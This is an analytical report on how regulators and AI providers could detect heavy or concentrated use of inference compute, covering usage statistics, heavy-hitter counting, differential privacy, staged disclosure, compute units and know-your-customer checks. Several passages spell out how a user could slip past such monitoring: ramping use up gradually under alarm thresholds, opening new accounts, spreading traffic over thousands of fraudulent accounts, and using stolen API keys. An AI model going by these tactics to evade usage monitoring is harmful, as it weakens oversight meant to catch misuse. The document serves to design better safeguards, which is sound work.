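Electricity totals are even less informative. China's computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 30% more than in 2024, according to a research report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, cited in *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (文, 2026). The China Electricity Council, an industry association, uses a narrower category, internet data services. Their consumption had passed 60 billion kilowatt-hours by mid-September 2026, up more than 40% on a year earlier, according to *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (每经网, 2026).

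During 2025, China's daily token use rose about a hundredfold, while the electricity used by its computing facilities rose by less than a third. These facilities also do much other work, such as storing files and streaming video, and AI chips and software have probably become more efficient. If a hundredfold increase in a whole country's token use has so little effect on the electricity figures, one person's use has no visible effect. For a rough estimate, suppose the heavy user's model has 100 billion active parameters and runs on chips that reach a tenth of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draw one kilowatt each, including cooling. The 10¹⁰ tokens then need about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, or 0.00004% of what China's computing facilities used in an average month of 2025.

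### How unequal is the use?

No large provider publishes how many tokens its heaviest users consume. The best public substitute is revenue, which Anthropic had to break down in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. These customers, roughly 0.03% of all customers, accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest.

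An average is nearly meaningless for such a group. Dividing the revenue by the number of customers gives about $880 each, but the small customers paid about $230 on average and the large ones about $2.2 million. The overall average is therefore almost four times the small customers' average and about 1/2,500 of the large customers'. It can also change when most customers' spending doesn't. If the 11,900 large customers doubled their spending and everyone else's stayed the same, the average would rise by 74%.

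The example has the same weakness. The average is one million tokens if all billion users consume exactly that, but also if 100,000 users consume 10¹⁰ tokens each and the rest consume nothing. A regulator who knew only the total and the number of users couldn't distinguish these cases. Statistics about the heaviest users, such as the share of tokens consumed by the top 0.1%, would distinguish them.

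The heavy user's spending in the example isn't especially rare. At $100,000 a month, it comes to $1.2 million a year, which is below the average for Anthropic's large customers. The number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year grew from 500 in February 2026 to more than 1,000 by early April, according to the analyst firm Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Most of these customers are presumably companies with many employees, so spending $1.2 million would be much more unusual for one person than for one account.

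The very largest customers are big enough to affect the total. Anthropic's top five brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about 5% each, which is as large as the monthly swing in the example. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports from the prospectus that two unnamed customers accounted for 12% each that year, which would be about $550 million each. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding assistants that resell access to Anthropic's models. If the guess is right, Anthropic's largest customers were intermediaries, and each account combined the usage of many end users. A heavy user could be as hard to find within one of these accounts as among Anthropic's direct customers.

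Heavy users can also be completely invisible in revenue figures, because subscribers pay a flat fee. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, it expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said some people were running its coding agent around the clock, and others were sharing accounts or reselling access. One user had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computation on a $200 plan. This person would have looked like any other $200 subscriber in a breakdown by revenue. The company could see the difference because it counted use per account.

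One of Anthropic's own projects shows more clearly how much one actor can use in a short time. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 of its agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. The search helped identify an enzyme system that the company is still studying. The heavy user in the example could pay for nearly 50 searches of this size every month.

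Even a large group of unwelcome customers may not be visible in a total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of the revenue from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. For the first nine months of 2026, 5% to 7% of revenue is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers were not necessarily dangerous or heavy users, since the estimate includes any who only breached commercial terms. But if they had all left in one month, ordinary growth could have hidden the loss. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or about 7% a month.

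### The same problem with plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has to find small losses in large flows. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. To account for the plutonium, inspectors take the amount in the plant at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and then subtract what is there at the end. The difference, called material unaccounted for, would be zero if nobody had removed anything and every measurement were perfect.

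The error in measuring nuclear material grows with the amount of material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for the plutonium balance of a reprocessing plant. It also defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. A plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, on its annual balance.

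For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be 3.29 times the uncertainty, or about 263 kilograms. At a plant a hundredth of the size, the figure is 2.6 kilograms, well below a significant quantity. The dangerous amount stays fixed while the error grows with the plant, just as 10¹⁰ tokens stays the same while the provider's total and its swings grow.

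Inspectors therefore don't rely on annual totals alone. They can close the balance more often, divide the plant into smaller areas and balance each one separately, and use seals and cameras to detect movements directly. The closest equivalent for inference is to count tokens for each user account over short periods.

The comparison between token totals and plutonium balances has limits. A plutonium balance should be zero, so any large departure needs an explanation, whereas there is no correct number of tokens for a provider to serve in a month, so an unexpected total proves little. But providers count tokens almost exactly because they charge for them, and they can use their billing records to separate a heavy user from the legitimate use that hides that user in the total. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant have no such records for missing plutonium.

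### What can a regulator learn from a total?

A total shows overall growth, which helps governments plan power stations or estimate how quickly people are adopting AI. China's figures are rough, but they show a thousandfold increase in two years, which would still be large after any plausible correction. However, a total can't show whether the growth comes from more people or from more tokens per person. Agents make growth in tokens per person more likely, because a customer can delegate longer tasks without adding users.

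A total also sets an upper bound. No user can consume more than everyone combined, and the number of users who reach a threshold θ can't be greater than

total ÷ θ

If θ is 10¹⁰ tokens, at most 100,000 of the example provider's billion users, or 0.01%, could have reached the threshold. A regulator who planned to review everyone above it would therefore know the largest possible workload in advance. This limit holds however use is distributed among users, if the total is complete. A regulator could test whether it is complete by comparing reported use with the capacity of the provider's chips.

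For a large provider, the total is a very loose limit on any single user. In the example, one customer could spend $10 billion in a month without exceeding it. *Position* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. The total only rules out actors with more resources than all of the provider's customers combined.

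For a small provider, the bound can be enough to rule out a very heavy user. If a company serves 5×10⁹ tokens a month in total, none of its customers can have consumed 10¹⁰ in a month, and a regulator can know this without seeing any accounts. If the company serves 10¹², at most 100 customers can have consumed that much.

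## Which measurements would reveal concentrated use?

A provider can summarise per-user consumption in many ways, but most summaries make a heavy user almost as hard to detect as the total does. Comparing them requires a full distribution of use for the example from the previous section (a billion users, 10¹⁵ tokens a month, one user with 10¹⁰). The distribution below is invented, but it is roughly as unequal as Anthropic's revenue, and its five largest accounts hold 5% each, like Anthropic's top five customers.

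| Tokens in the month | Users | Average per user | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ or more | 5 | 5×10¹³ | 25% |
| 10¹² to 10¹³ | 50 | 3×10¹² | 15% |
| 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 500 | 3×10¹¹ | 15% |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ | 4,000 | 3×10¹⁰ | 12% |
| 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 30,000 | 3×10⁹ | 9% |
| Below 10⁹ | About 999,965,000 | 240,000 | 24% |

The heavy user is one of the 4,000 with between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ tokens.

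Traffic on real services is about this lopsided. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed requests to models on Alibaba's cloud. For one small language model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. For a reasoning model, 10 of 25,913 clients sent half. A client here can be a single person or an application with many users.

### Statistics for a single month

The mean is the least useful measurement because the heavy user raises it by only ten tokens (seven or eight English words), from 999,990 to 1,000,000.

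A regulator could instead ask for the share of tokens that the heaviest users consume. In the example, the 4,555 users with at least 10¹⁰ tokens consume 67% of the total. Without the heavy user, that share would be only 0.0003 percentage points lower.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index looks more promising. Competition authorities use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of everyone's squared share:

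HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The index runs from 1/N, when all N users consume the same amount, to 1, when one user consumes everything. Squaring the shares gives large ones extra weight. If all the other users in the example consumed equal amounts, the index would be 10⁻⁹ without the heavy user. Including the heavy user would raise it by 10%, which is 10,000 times the percentage by which they raise the mean.

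With the distribution in the table, the advantage disappears. The index is 0.013, and the five largest accounts contribute 96% of it. The heavy user's share is 10⁻⁵, so their squared share adds only 10⁻¹⁰. If one of the five largest accounts grew from 5% to 5.1% of the total, its squared share would rise by 0.0001, a million times the heavy user's contribution. The index would fall slightly when the heavy user arrived, because their tokens would reduce every other account's share, and this would lower the index by more than the heavy user's squared share would raise it. A new user would need about 2.6% of all tokens to raise the index at all. A regulator who used the index to look for concentrated use would mostly be tracking a few big business customers.

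Extreme percentiles avoid this problem because they depend on rank rather than on size. The 99.999th percentile is the consumption of the user ranked 10,000th from the top, which in the example lies between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ tokens. Adding one heavy user moves everyone below them down one place, which barely changes the percentile, however much that user consumes. Percentiles are useful for choosing a threshold because they show what level of use is unusual, but they can't show that a particular person has crossed it.

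The number of users in each band of consumption, shown in the second column of the table, is the first of these statistics to count the heavy user as one person rather than as a tiny share of tokens. That user raises the count for their band from 3,999 to 4,000, which nobody would notice because a growing provider gains and loses large customers every month.

Splitting the bands by type of account helps a lot, because such heavy use is much rarer among individuals than among companies. Suppose that only four of the 4,555 accounts with at least 10¹⁰ tokens are personal, including the heavy user's. That user has then raised the number of such accounts from three to four, which a regulator could notice and ask about. Splitting further, by country or age of account, would make the groups smaller and each member more visible, but it would also make the members easier to identify.

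The maximum in the example is 5×10¹³ tokens, 5,000 times what the heavy user consumed. It belongs to one of the five largest accounts, quite possibly an intermediary. It is a tighter upper bound on any one account's use than the total, since no account consumed more than 5% of the tokens. Among personal accounts, the maximum could well be the heavy user's own consumption.

Only a list of every account above a threshold is certain to include the heavy user, as long as they use a single account. With a threshold of 10¹⁰ tokens, the list in the example has 4,555 accounts. Someone then has to find out which accounts deserve attention, and nearly all will belong to companies doing ordinary work.

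An inspector who compared the load on machines, instead of the use by each account, would see little sign of concentrated use. *SMetric* (2026), a paper on how to distribute requests among machines, examined two records of real traffic in which the top 25% of sessions accounted for more than 80% of the tokens. The load could still be spread evenly across the machines, because an average of more than 40 requests arrived each minute for every group of chips serving them.

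### Changes over time

A provider can also compare each user with their own past. A simple measure is

jump = this month's tokens ÷ median of the user's earlier months

If the heavy user previously consumed the average of one million tokens, their use has jumped by a factor of 10,000. Few companies that have always consumed 10¹⁰ tokens would show a similar jump, so sorting the list of 4,555 accounts by the size of the jump would put the heavy user near the top. This measure can also identify someone whose use is still too low for the list.

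A new account has no earlier months of use, so the heavy user could avoid the comparison by opening one. The provider could count very high initial use on any new account as a jump, but it would then also flag each new corporate customer.

Established customers cause false alarms too. Xiang and colleagues found that the largest clients were stable in most respects, such as the length of their prompts and answers, but not in how many requests they sent. Changes in these clients' volume explained most of the bursts in total requests. For such clients, a sudden change in the kind of request might be a better warning than a change in the number. This is a guess, because they were studying how to plan capacity, not how to find misuse.

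A user can evade the jump measure by increasing use gradually. Suppose the provider compares each month with the one before and raises an alarm when use doubles. Going from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ tokens is a factor of 10,000, or just over 13 doublings, so a user who stays just below the limit can get there in 14 months without an alarm. If the alarm requires a tenfold rise, five months are enough. Comparing weeks instead of months makes evasion faster, because the user can then almost double their use every week and get there in 14 weeks.

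The patient user still pays for the tokens consumed during the build-up. If usage doubles each month, these add up to about 10¹⁰ tokens, or another $100,000 at the example's price. The user can put those tokens to useful work, so the main drawback is the delay.

The provider could compare each user's current use with their use a year earlier. A user who nearly doubles every month would show about a 4,000-fold increase, but many honest customers would also show large increases, particularly those that had just started to use agents. A limit on yearly growth low enough to stop all evasion would be unworkable. Even a limit that held the heavy user to 12% growth a month, roughly the recent rate for Google's API, would only delay them from reaching 10¹⁰ tokens for almost seven years, and it would flag every customer growing faster than average. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because a user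 crosses it at the same level of use however slowly they approach. It makes sense to use the threshold to decide who is on the list and the yearly increase to decide whom to look at first.

More detailed records show patterns that monthly figures can't. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, studied a platform with 314,970 users and plotted 30 days of activity for two high-volume users. One used the same few models all month. The other also kept to a few models, except for a short period when they tried many more. The researchers also saw many accounts become active on one model at about the same time, and suggest that somebody may have spread traffic over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits.

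Dangerous use might not stand out even with good measures. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring for unusual patterns of compute could in principle work for tasks that invite misuse and benefit from a lot of inference, such as finding vulnerabilities in code. But they doubt that the amounts of compute involved are unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice, or that they will remain so if they are. AISI's results on cheap hacking runs support this doubt.

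### Finding heavy users without counting everyone

Computer scientists have studied the search for heavy users for decades, because the operator of a busy network may not have the memory to keep a counter for everyone who sends data through it. Jayadev Misra and David Gries published the classic method in 1982. It uses a fixed number of counters, k, and processes tokens as they arrive:

1. If the token's user already has a counter, add one to it.
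2. If the user has no counter and one is free, assign it to them and set it to one.
3. If no counter is free, subtract one from every counter, and free those that reach zero. The new token goes uncounted.

Suppose a monitor has two counters and processes five tokens, from Ana, Ana, Ben, Cem and Ana again. After three tokens, Ana's counter is at two and Ben's is at one. No counter is free for Cem's token, so both counters drop by one, which leaves Ana at one and removes Ben's counter. The last token brings Ana back to two. She used three tokens, so her counter is one too low, but she still has a counter and the light users don't.

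Anderson, Bevin and colleagues (2017), in *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams*, give a short proof of how large the error can be. Each time step 3 happens, k + 1 tokens cancel out: one from each of the k counters, plus the new one. This can't happen more than total ÷ (k + 1) times, and each time a user's counter falls behind by at most one. Therefore

0 ≤ true count − counter ≤ total ÷ (k + 1)

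A user with a 0.001% share uses one token in every 100,000. With k = 100,000, the error is always slightly smaller than that user's consumption, so their counter can't be at zero when the month ends. About 100,000 counters are therefore enough to detect the heavy user among a billion people.

The heavy user is certain to have a counter, but in the worst case that counter is almost at zero, and most of the other counters belong to people who consumed far less. The operator can go through the data again and count the exact usage of everyone who still has a counter. Alternatively, using a million counters would reduce the maximum error to 10⁹ tokens, a tenth of what the heavy user consumed.

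When a few users dominate, the method does better than the simple bound suggests. Anderson and colleagues cite a second bound, which leaves out the j heaviest users:

error ≤ tokens of everyone else ÷ (k + 1 − j)

In the example, leaving out the 4,555 users who together used 67% of the tokens gives a maximum error of 3.5×10⁹, so the heavy user's counter would show at least 6.5×10⁹. Very large accounts distort the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, but they make this method more accurate.

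Anderson and colleagues describe a practical version that adds a whole request at once, weighted by its size, instead of processing tokens one by one. It can also merge the counters from several machines. *Tight Streaming Lower Bounds for Deterministic Approximate Counting* (2024) proves that any method without randomness that returns both the list and estimates this accurate needs at least as much memory as Misra and Gries's, up to a constant factor. With 100,000 counters, Misra and Gries's method needs on the order of a megabyte.

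A large AI provider hardly needs to save memory this way. Storing an eight-byte identifier and an eight-byte count for each of a billion users takes 16 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server. Providers already meter every account for billing, and Ansari expects that they could comply soon if a regulator required such accounting. The method could be useful to a relay that doesn't want to keep a lasting record of all its users. For everyone else, the hard question is how much of the information should leave the provider.

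### What a regulator learns from bands, pseudonyms and names

Counts of users in each usage band reveal very little about most people. A regulator who reads that 30,000 users consumed between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ tokens learns nothing about any one of them. Small counts, however, can identify someone. If a report shows a single personal account above 10¹⁰ tokens in a small country, people who know that somebody there runs agents day and night may guess whose it is. Statistical offices often withhold such counts for this reason, but here they are the ones that help detect concentrated use.

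In pseudonymous records, the provider replaces each name with a code that stays the same from month to month. A regulator can then follow an account over time, calculate jumps in its use and see whether the same few accounts always use the most. A record of every request reveals far more than a monthly total per code, which shows how much someone uses and whether it is growing.

Nixon and colleagues published such request records for a full year. Each contains the time, the model, the number of tokens and a pseudonymous user number, but no text. The researchers could still reconstruct probable conversations. A chat program resends the whole earlier exchange with each new message, so they looked for an earlier request, from the same user to the same model, whose prompt and answer would just fit inside the new prompt. When a user sent several requests to the same model, about half followed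 the previous one within a tenth of a second, so software must have sent them. Anyone with these records can see when a user is active and whether a person or a program is sending the requests.

Pseudonyms also fail when some details of an account's use are public. Anthropic, for example, has published how long its attack on HAWK took and what it cost. Someone with daily records for every pseudonym could look for an account that matches those figures, and might then see the rest of that account's use for the year.

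A regulator that has users' names can contact them, ask what the work was for, and add up one person's use across providers that assign different codes. Names also let a government see which people and companies rely heavily on AI, and how heavily, before anyone suspects them of anything. A company's usage can be a trade secret, since a competitor could estimate a product's growth from its token use.

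### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the best-known formal method for publishing statistics about a group while protecting its members. NIST, the US standards agency, explains it as adding random "noise" to data to obscure who the individuals are. In the precise definition, one compares two sets of data that are identical except that one person is missing from one of them. A method is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every possible result,

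probability with the person ≤ e^ε × probability without the person

and the same holds with the two exchanged. A small ε gives strong protection. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely because one person is in the data.

The usual method for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. One person can change a count by at most one, so a noise scale of 1/ε is enough. The standard deviation is then √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1.

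Noise of 1.4 makes no practical difference to a band with 4,000 users, so a provider could publish nearly the whole second column of the table in this form and lose almost no information. But the noise is larger than the change that one person makes. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether there is one personal account above the line or none. If they act only when the published count is above 2.3, they raise a false alarm in 5% of the months without such an account and detect a real one in 13.6% of cases. If they act on any count above 0.5, they detect 70% of real cases but raise a false alarm in 30% of the months without one.

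A cleverer kind of noise can't improve the 13.6%. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, restate the known limit for any test with a false-alarm rate α:

detection rate ≤ the smaller of e^ε × α and 1 − (1 − α) ÷ e^ε

With ε = 1 and α = 5%, the limit is 13.6%. Differential privacy is designed to hide any one person. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) therefore calls finding outliers and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and proposes publishing noisy counts of outliers instead of identifying them. *DPOAD* (2022) concludes that detecting anomalies with reasonable accuracy requires relaxing the privacy guarantee somewhat.

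The relaxation would have to be large. A formula in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) implies that a regulator needs an ε of at least 2.94 to detect 95% of real cases with a 5% false-alarm rate. With ordinary Laplace noise, the figure is 4.6, and at that level one person's data can make some results 100 times as likely. Terada and colleagues calculate that, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the guarantee for the 2020 US census data used to draw electoral districts is equivalent to an ε of about 2.94. A provider that adopted a guarantee as strong as the census's might therefore leave one heavy user detectable in principle, though not with Laplace noise on a simple count.

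Repeated reports make the choice harder because the values of ε add up. If a provider reports twelve monthly counts with ε = 1, a user who appears in all of them has only the protection of ε = 12 over the year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the provider would have to use ε = 1/12 each month, which would increase the noise to about 17.

A weaker privacy guarantee leaves heavy users visible. Lebeda and Tětek (2023), in *Better Differentially Private Approximate Histograms and Heavy Hitters using the Misra-Gries Sketch*, add noise to Misra and Gries's counters. Their definition of privacy compares datasets that differ by one item in the stream, not by one person. If the items are requests, the method hides whether someone sent one particular request, and the noise needed for that is tiny next to the count of a user who sent a million. The method also deletes very small counters, so people who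 sent only a few requests drop out of the result. This protects a heavy user's individual requests but not the fact that they are a heavy user, which is attractive to a regulator but probably gives up what matters most to a privacy advocate.

### The privacy objection and staged disclosure

The objection to per-user reporting is that it puts people under observation because of how much they use a tool, without any evidence of wrongdoing. Most of the users reported would be companies, researchers and programmers. A government could later use the list of users for other purposes, and anyone who stole it would learn who runs the largest AI projects. Ansari thinks privacy law is a bigger obstacle for monitoring inference than for monitoring training, because monitoring individual requests affects users directly. Ansari also thinks the legal arrangements are much less developed than the technology.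 Goemans and colleagues note that critics have judged even know-your-customer rules for cloud providers incompatible with privacy regulation.

The usual reply is to release information in stages, each requiring a stronger reason than the last. Goemans and colleagues describe a last stage in which selected logs could be opened if an automatic filter finds signs of dangerous content and the same customer's compute use spikes, unless the use fits the legitimate purposes of a customer whose identity the provider has verified. Neither signal would be enough alone. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether this is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

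Earlier stages could use the less revealing measurements. In the example, the regulator would first receive only the number of accounts in each usage band, split by account type, and would see that personal accounts above 10¹⁰ tokens had gone from three to four. That would justify a request for the monthly totals of those four accounts under pseudonyms, one of which would show a 10,000-fold jump. The provider would then check that account for a second warning sign and release the name and relevant logs only if it found one, perhaps after approval by a court or another independent body. Out of a billion users, the regulator would have received individual figures for four and the name of at most one.

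This answers much of the objection, but the first stage works only with exact counts. Noise of 1.4 would hide the change from three to four, so the small groups can't have strong differential privacy. The first stage also works only for personal accounts. A heavy user with a business account would be one of more than 4,500, and the regulator would have no reason to ask for the next stage. The provider would have to search its own list for jumps and other warning signs and report what it found, so the regulator would depend on the provider's diligence.

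Monthly reports are also too slow to stop a short project. The HAWK attack took 60 hours, so a similar project could finish weeks before the regulator saw the first count. Only the provider, whose own figures are minutes old, could intervene in time.

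## How is one user's compute counted, and who counts as one user?

The examples so far have used a threshold of 10¹⁰ tokens a month. The amount of computation this represents depends on the model, and a provider's records show usage by account rather than by person. The differences between models, and between accounts and people, are both large enough to change who exceeds the threshold.

### Tokens, FLOP, money and machine-hours

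Tokens are the most convenient unit because providers already count them for billing. Their main weakness is that a large model does more computation per token than a small one. A provider can correct for this by applying the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token to each model separately and adding up the results:

user's FLOP ≈ 2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + …

Here P₁ is the number of active parameters in one model and T₁ is the number of tokens the user put through it. The sum covers every model the user used.

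Suppose two customers each consume 10¹⁰ tokens in a month. One uses a model with 10 billion active parameters, which takes 2×10²⁰ FLOP. The other uses a model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes 2×10²¹ FLOP, ten times as much. A third customer who sent 90% of 10¹⁰ tokens to the small model and 10% to the large one would use 3.8×10²⁰ FLOP, more than half of it on the large model.

Converting tokens into compute requires the number of active parameters, which companies often keep secret. They could do the calculation themselves and report only the result. But a newer model may do more with the same compute, so a regulator needs to know which model was used as well as how much compute.

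Caching can cause an even larger error than model size. An agent sends its whole history again with each new request. If each of 100 requests adds 2,000 tokens to that history, the first prompt has 2,000 tokens, the last has 200,000, and all of them together have 10.1 million. But if the provider stores its intermediate results throughout, the model has to process only 200,000 tokens from scratch. A plain count of input tokens would be about 50 times too high. (Cached text is not quite free, because attention still relates each new token to it.) For the formula above, a better count is

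T = uncached input + input written to the cache + output

The output count has to include the reasoning that many models write but customers never see in full. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, anyone who counts only the answer misses nearly 98% of what it wrote. A company that estimated its customers' use from saved conversations could make this mistake, though providers don't.

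Measuring use by spending corrects some of these errors, since providers generally charge more for larger models and less for cached text, but it introduces others. Anthropic charges half price for batch requests, so someone who makes thousands of independent attempts at a problem and can wait for the answers gets twice as many tokens for the same $100,000. Anthropic's cost report also leaves out its Priority Tier service level, which its usage report includes. Spending doesn't reveal heavy use at all under flat-fee subscriptions, and falling prices would make a fixed dollar threshold looser every year.

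Companies that rent out hardware count machine-hours. Customers pay for a rented machine even when it is idle, so machine-hours give only an upper limit on the computation. A server with eight chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform about 2×10²² FLOP in 30 days. At a tenth of that speed it would perform 2×10²¹, and if left idle it would perform almost none.

| Unit | Who has the figure | Main sources of error |
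|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Model provider | Model size, cached text, reasoning that the customer doesn't see |
| FLOP | Model provider, by calculation | Secret parameter counts, attention over long histories |
| Money | Model provider | Discounts, flat fees, price changes |
| Machine-hours | Cloud provider | Idle machines, small batches |

FLOP calculated from itemised token counts is the best of these units for customers of a model provider. When customers rent machines and run a model themselves, machine-hours may be the only figure anyone else has.

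### What providers already record

The large providers record nearly everything that this calculation needs. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Usage*, lists input, output and cached tokens, as well as tokens written to the cache. Customers can break these down by model, project, user, API key and service level, and can separate batch requests from others. Anthropic offers similar categories and some extra breakdowns, including one by the length of the context (the text that the model has in view), which would help to correct for attention. Google Cloud includes token counts with each response and separately lists tokens used for hidden reasoning, which it calls "thoughts".

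| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the record | Totals for a period | Totals per minute, hour or day | Counts for each response |
| Main input figure | Includes cached text | Excludes cached text | Includes cached text |
| Text written to the cache | Separate, by storage time | Separate | No separate figure |
| Hidden reasoning | No separate figure | No separate figure | Separate |

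Ansari found that OpenAI and Anthropic give a separate count of reasoning tokens with each response. The companies therefore have this detail even where their summaries leave it out. None of the three gives FLOP figures.

The differences in the table would matter if a regulator asked each company only for "input tokens". For the agent above, OpenAI's and Google's main figures would be 10.1 million. Anthropic's could be far below 200,000, because Anthropic counts new text that goes into the cache in a separate category. A reporting rule would have to specify which categories to add up.

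A rule for counting a user's compute would also have to cover work that providers don't measure in tokens. OpenAI counts generated images by number, transcribed speech in seconds and synthetic speech in characters. A rule that covered only tokens would miss these, although they probably matter less for the kinds of misuse that benefit from a lot of inference.

### Accounts, organisations and people

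The word "user" can mean at least four things. An account is a login or set of keys with one bill. An organisation may have several accounts, or one account that many employees share. An end user is a person whose requests reach the provider through someone else's product. A coordinated group is several people or accounts that pursue one goal, whether or not they share a legal identity.

For misuse, the coordinated group is the right unit, because its members can pool their results. Ten people who each use 10⁹ tokens on the same attack together use 10¹⁰. But a provider usually cannot tell whether users share a goal, and employees of an ordinary company share goals too. A firm with 1,000 programmers who each use 50 million tokens a month uses 5×10¹⁰, five times the 10¹⁰ threshold, even if none of them does anything unusual.

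Intermediaries make this much worse. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant to 200,000 engineers, each of whom uses 50 million tokens a month. The model provider sees one customer using 10¹³ tokens a month. That is a thousand times the threshold, and the customer exceeds it every month, so exceeding it is not informative. If one engineer starts using 10¹⁰ tokens a month, 200 times as much as a colleague, the company's total rises by only 0.1%.

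End-user identifiers, the scrambled strings that an intermediary can attach to requests, would let the provider count each engineer separately. Intermediaries have a commercial reason to use them. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a customer whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly look dangerous first gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation. With identifiers, it can block one end user instead. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns customers of this relay service that requests without an identifier share a single identity, so one person's violation can affect the entire account.

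Counting tokens by identifier would take little technical work, since OpenAI receives the identifier with the same request it meters for billing. Its usage reports don't currently offer this breakdown. It is harder to establish that one identifier corresponds to one person. Identifiers are optional, and they don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or between sessions, so the intermediary has to send the same string every time. OpenAI also leaves it to the intermediary to stop a blocked user from opening a new account. If an intermediary lets anyone sign up with a new email address, one heavy user can open ten accounts in a few minutes and be counted as ten light users.

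Identifiers also don't match across intermediaries. OpenRouter combines the user identifier it receives with other information and sends the provider a new hash. Someone who reaches OpenAI through OpenRouter one day and through Vercel the next would probably appear as two users.

The intermediary could do the counting instead. Databricks, a data company whose customers route requests to many models through its gateway, already sells a tool for this. Its *Set budgets and spend limits for Unity Gateway* explains that an administrator can set a daily or monthly spending limit for each employee, such as $25 a day in one example. When someone reaches the limit, the software can send an email, block further requests or notify another program of who reached it. The software can also count spending on other companies' models, which it estimates from tokens and published prices.

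If a law required intermediaries to report end users above a threshold, they could therefore comply using existing methods, and the provider would never need to learn about the other 199,999 engineers. Such a law would have to consider gaps in the Databricks tool, which doesn't cover reserved capacity or requests that bypass the gateway. The tool's limits are also approximate, because requests already in progress continue. More seriously, the law would rely on intermediaries to report honestly, and some of the most worrying traffic comes through dishonest ones.

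### Know-your-customer checks

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued that the US government should require companies that provide computing power for advanced AI development to establish who their customers are before doing business with them, as banks must. In Ansari's description, the proposal treats access to cloud computing as a chokepoint, much as rules against money laundering treat access to the banking system. Heim and other colleagues later developed the idea into four roles for compute providers: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers report and enforcing rules.

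Of the roles a cloud provider could play, record-keeper is the most relevant to inference. If a provider had to verify each customer's identity and keep it with a record of the machine-hours that customer used, an investigator could later establish who had enough computing power for a particular project. The provider wouldn't need to read anything the customer wrote.

Ansari thinks the argument about training also applies to inference, because the same companies often provide the machines for both, but thinks nobody has worked out how it would operate. Few customers train large models, and those who do are easy to identify and committed to long jobs. Inference customers send vast numbers of small requests, many of them from software.

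Providers could reduce the burden by checking identities only when use becomes substantial. In the invented distribution from the previous section, only 34,555 of the billion users consume at least 10⁹ tokens a month, a tenth of the threshold. A provider that asked for identity documents at that level would check about 0.0035% of its users. This seems feasible, and Ansari notes that Anthropic already collects identity documents in some circumstances. Verified identities would also let the provider add up one person's use across several accounts, which it can't do reliably with email addresses.

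Identity checks don't help when the person who uses an account isn't the person who opened it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole several companies' API keys and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The records would have attributed this use to the company whose key was stolen, even if its identity had been checked perfectly. An unexplained jump in that company's use would have been a better clue, if the attackers used enough compute to cause one.

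### One user with thousands of accounts

The best evidence on use split across accounts comes from attempts to copy Claude. Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

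That is about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic didn't publish token counts, but if an exchange takes 10,000 tokens (an assumption, and perhaps a low one for coding agents), the average account used 6.7 million tokens, or 1/1,500 of the 10¹⁰ line, and the accounts together used 1.6×10¹¹, or 16 times the line. This use may have been spread over more than one month.

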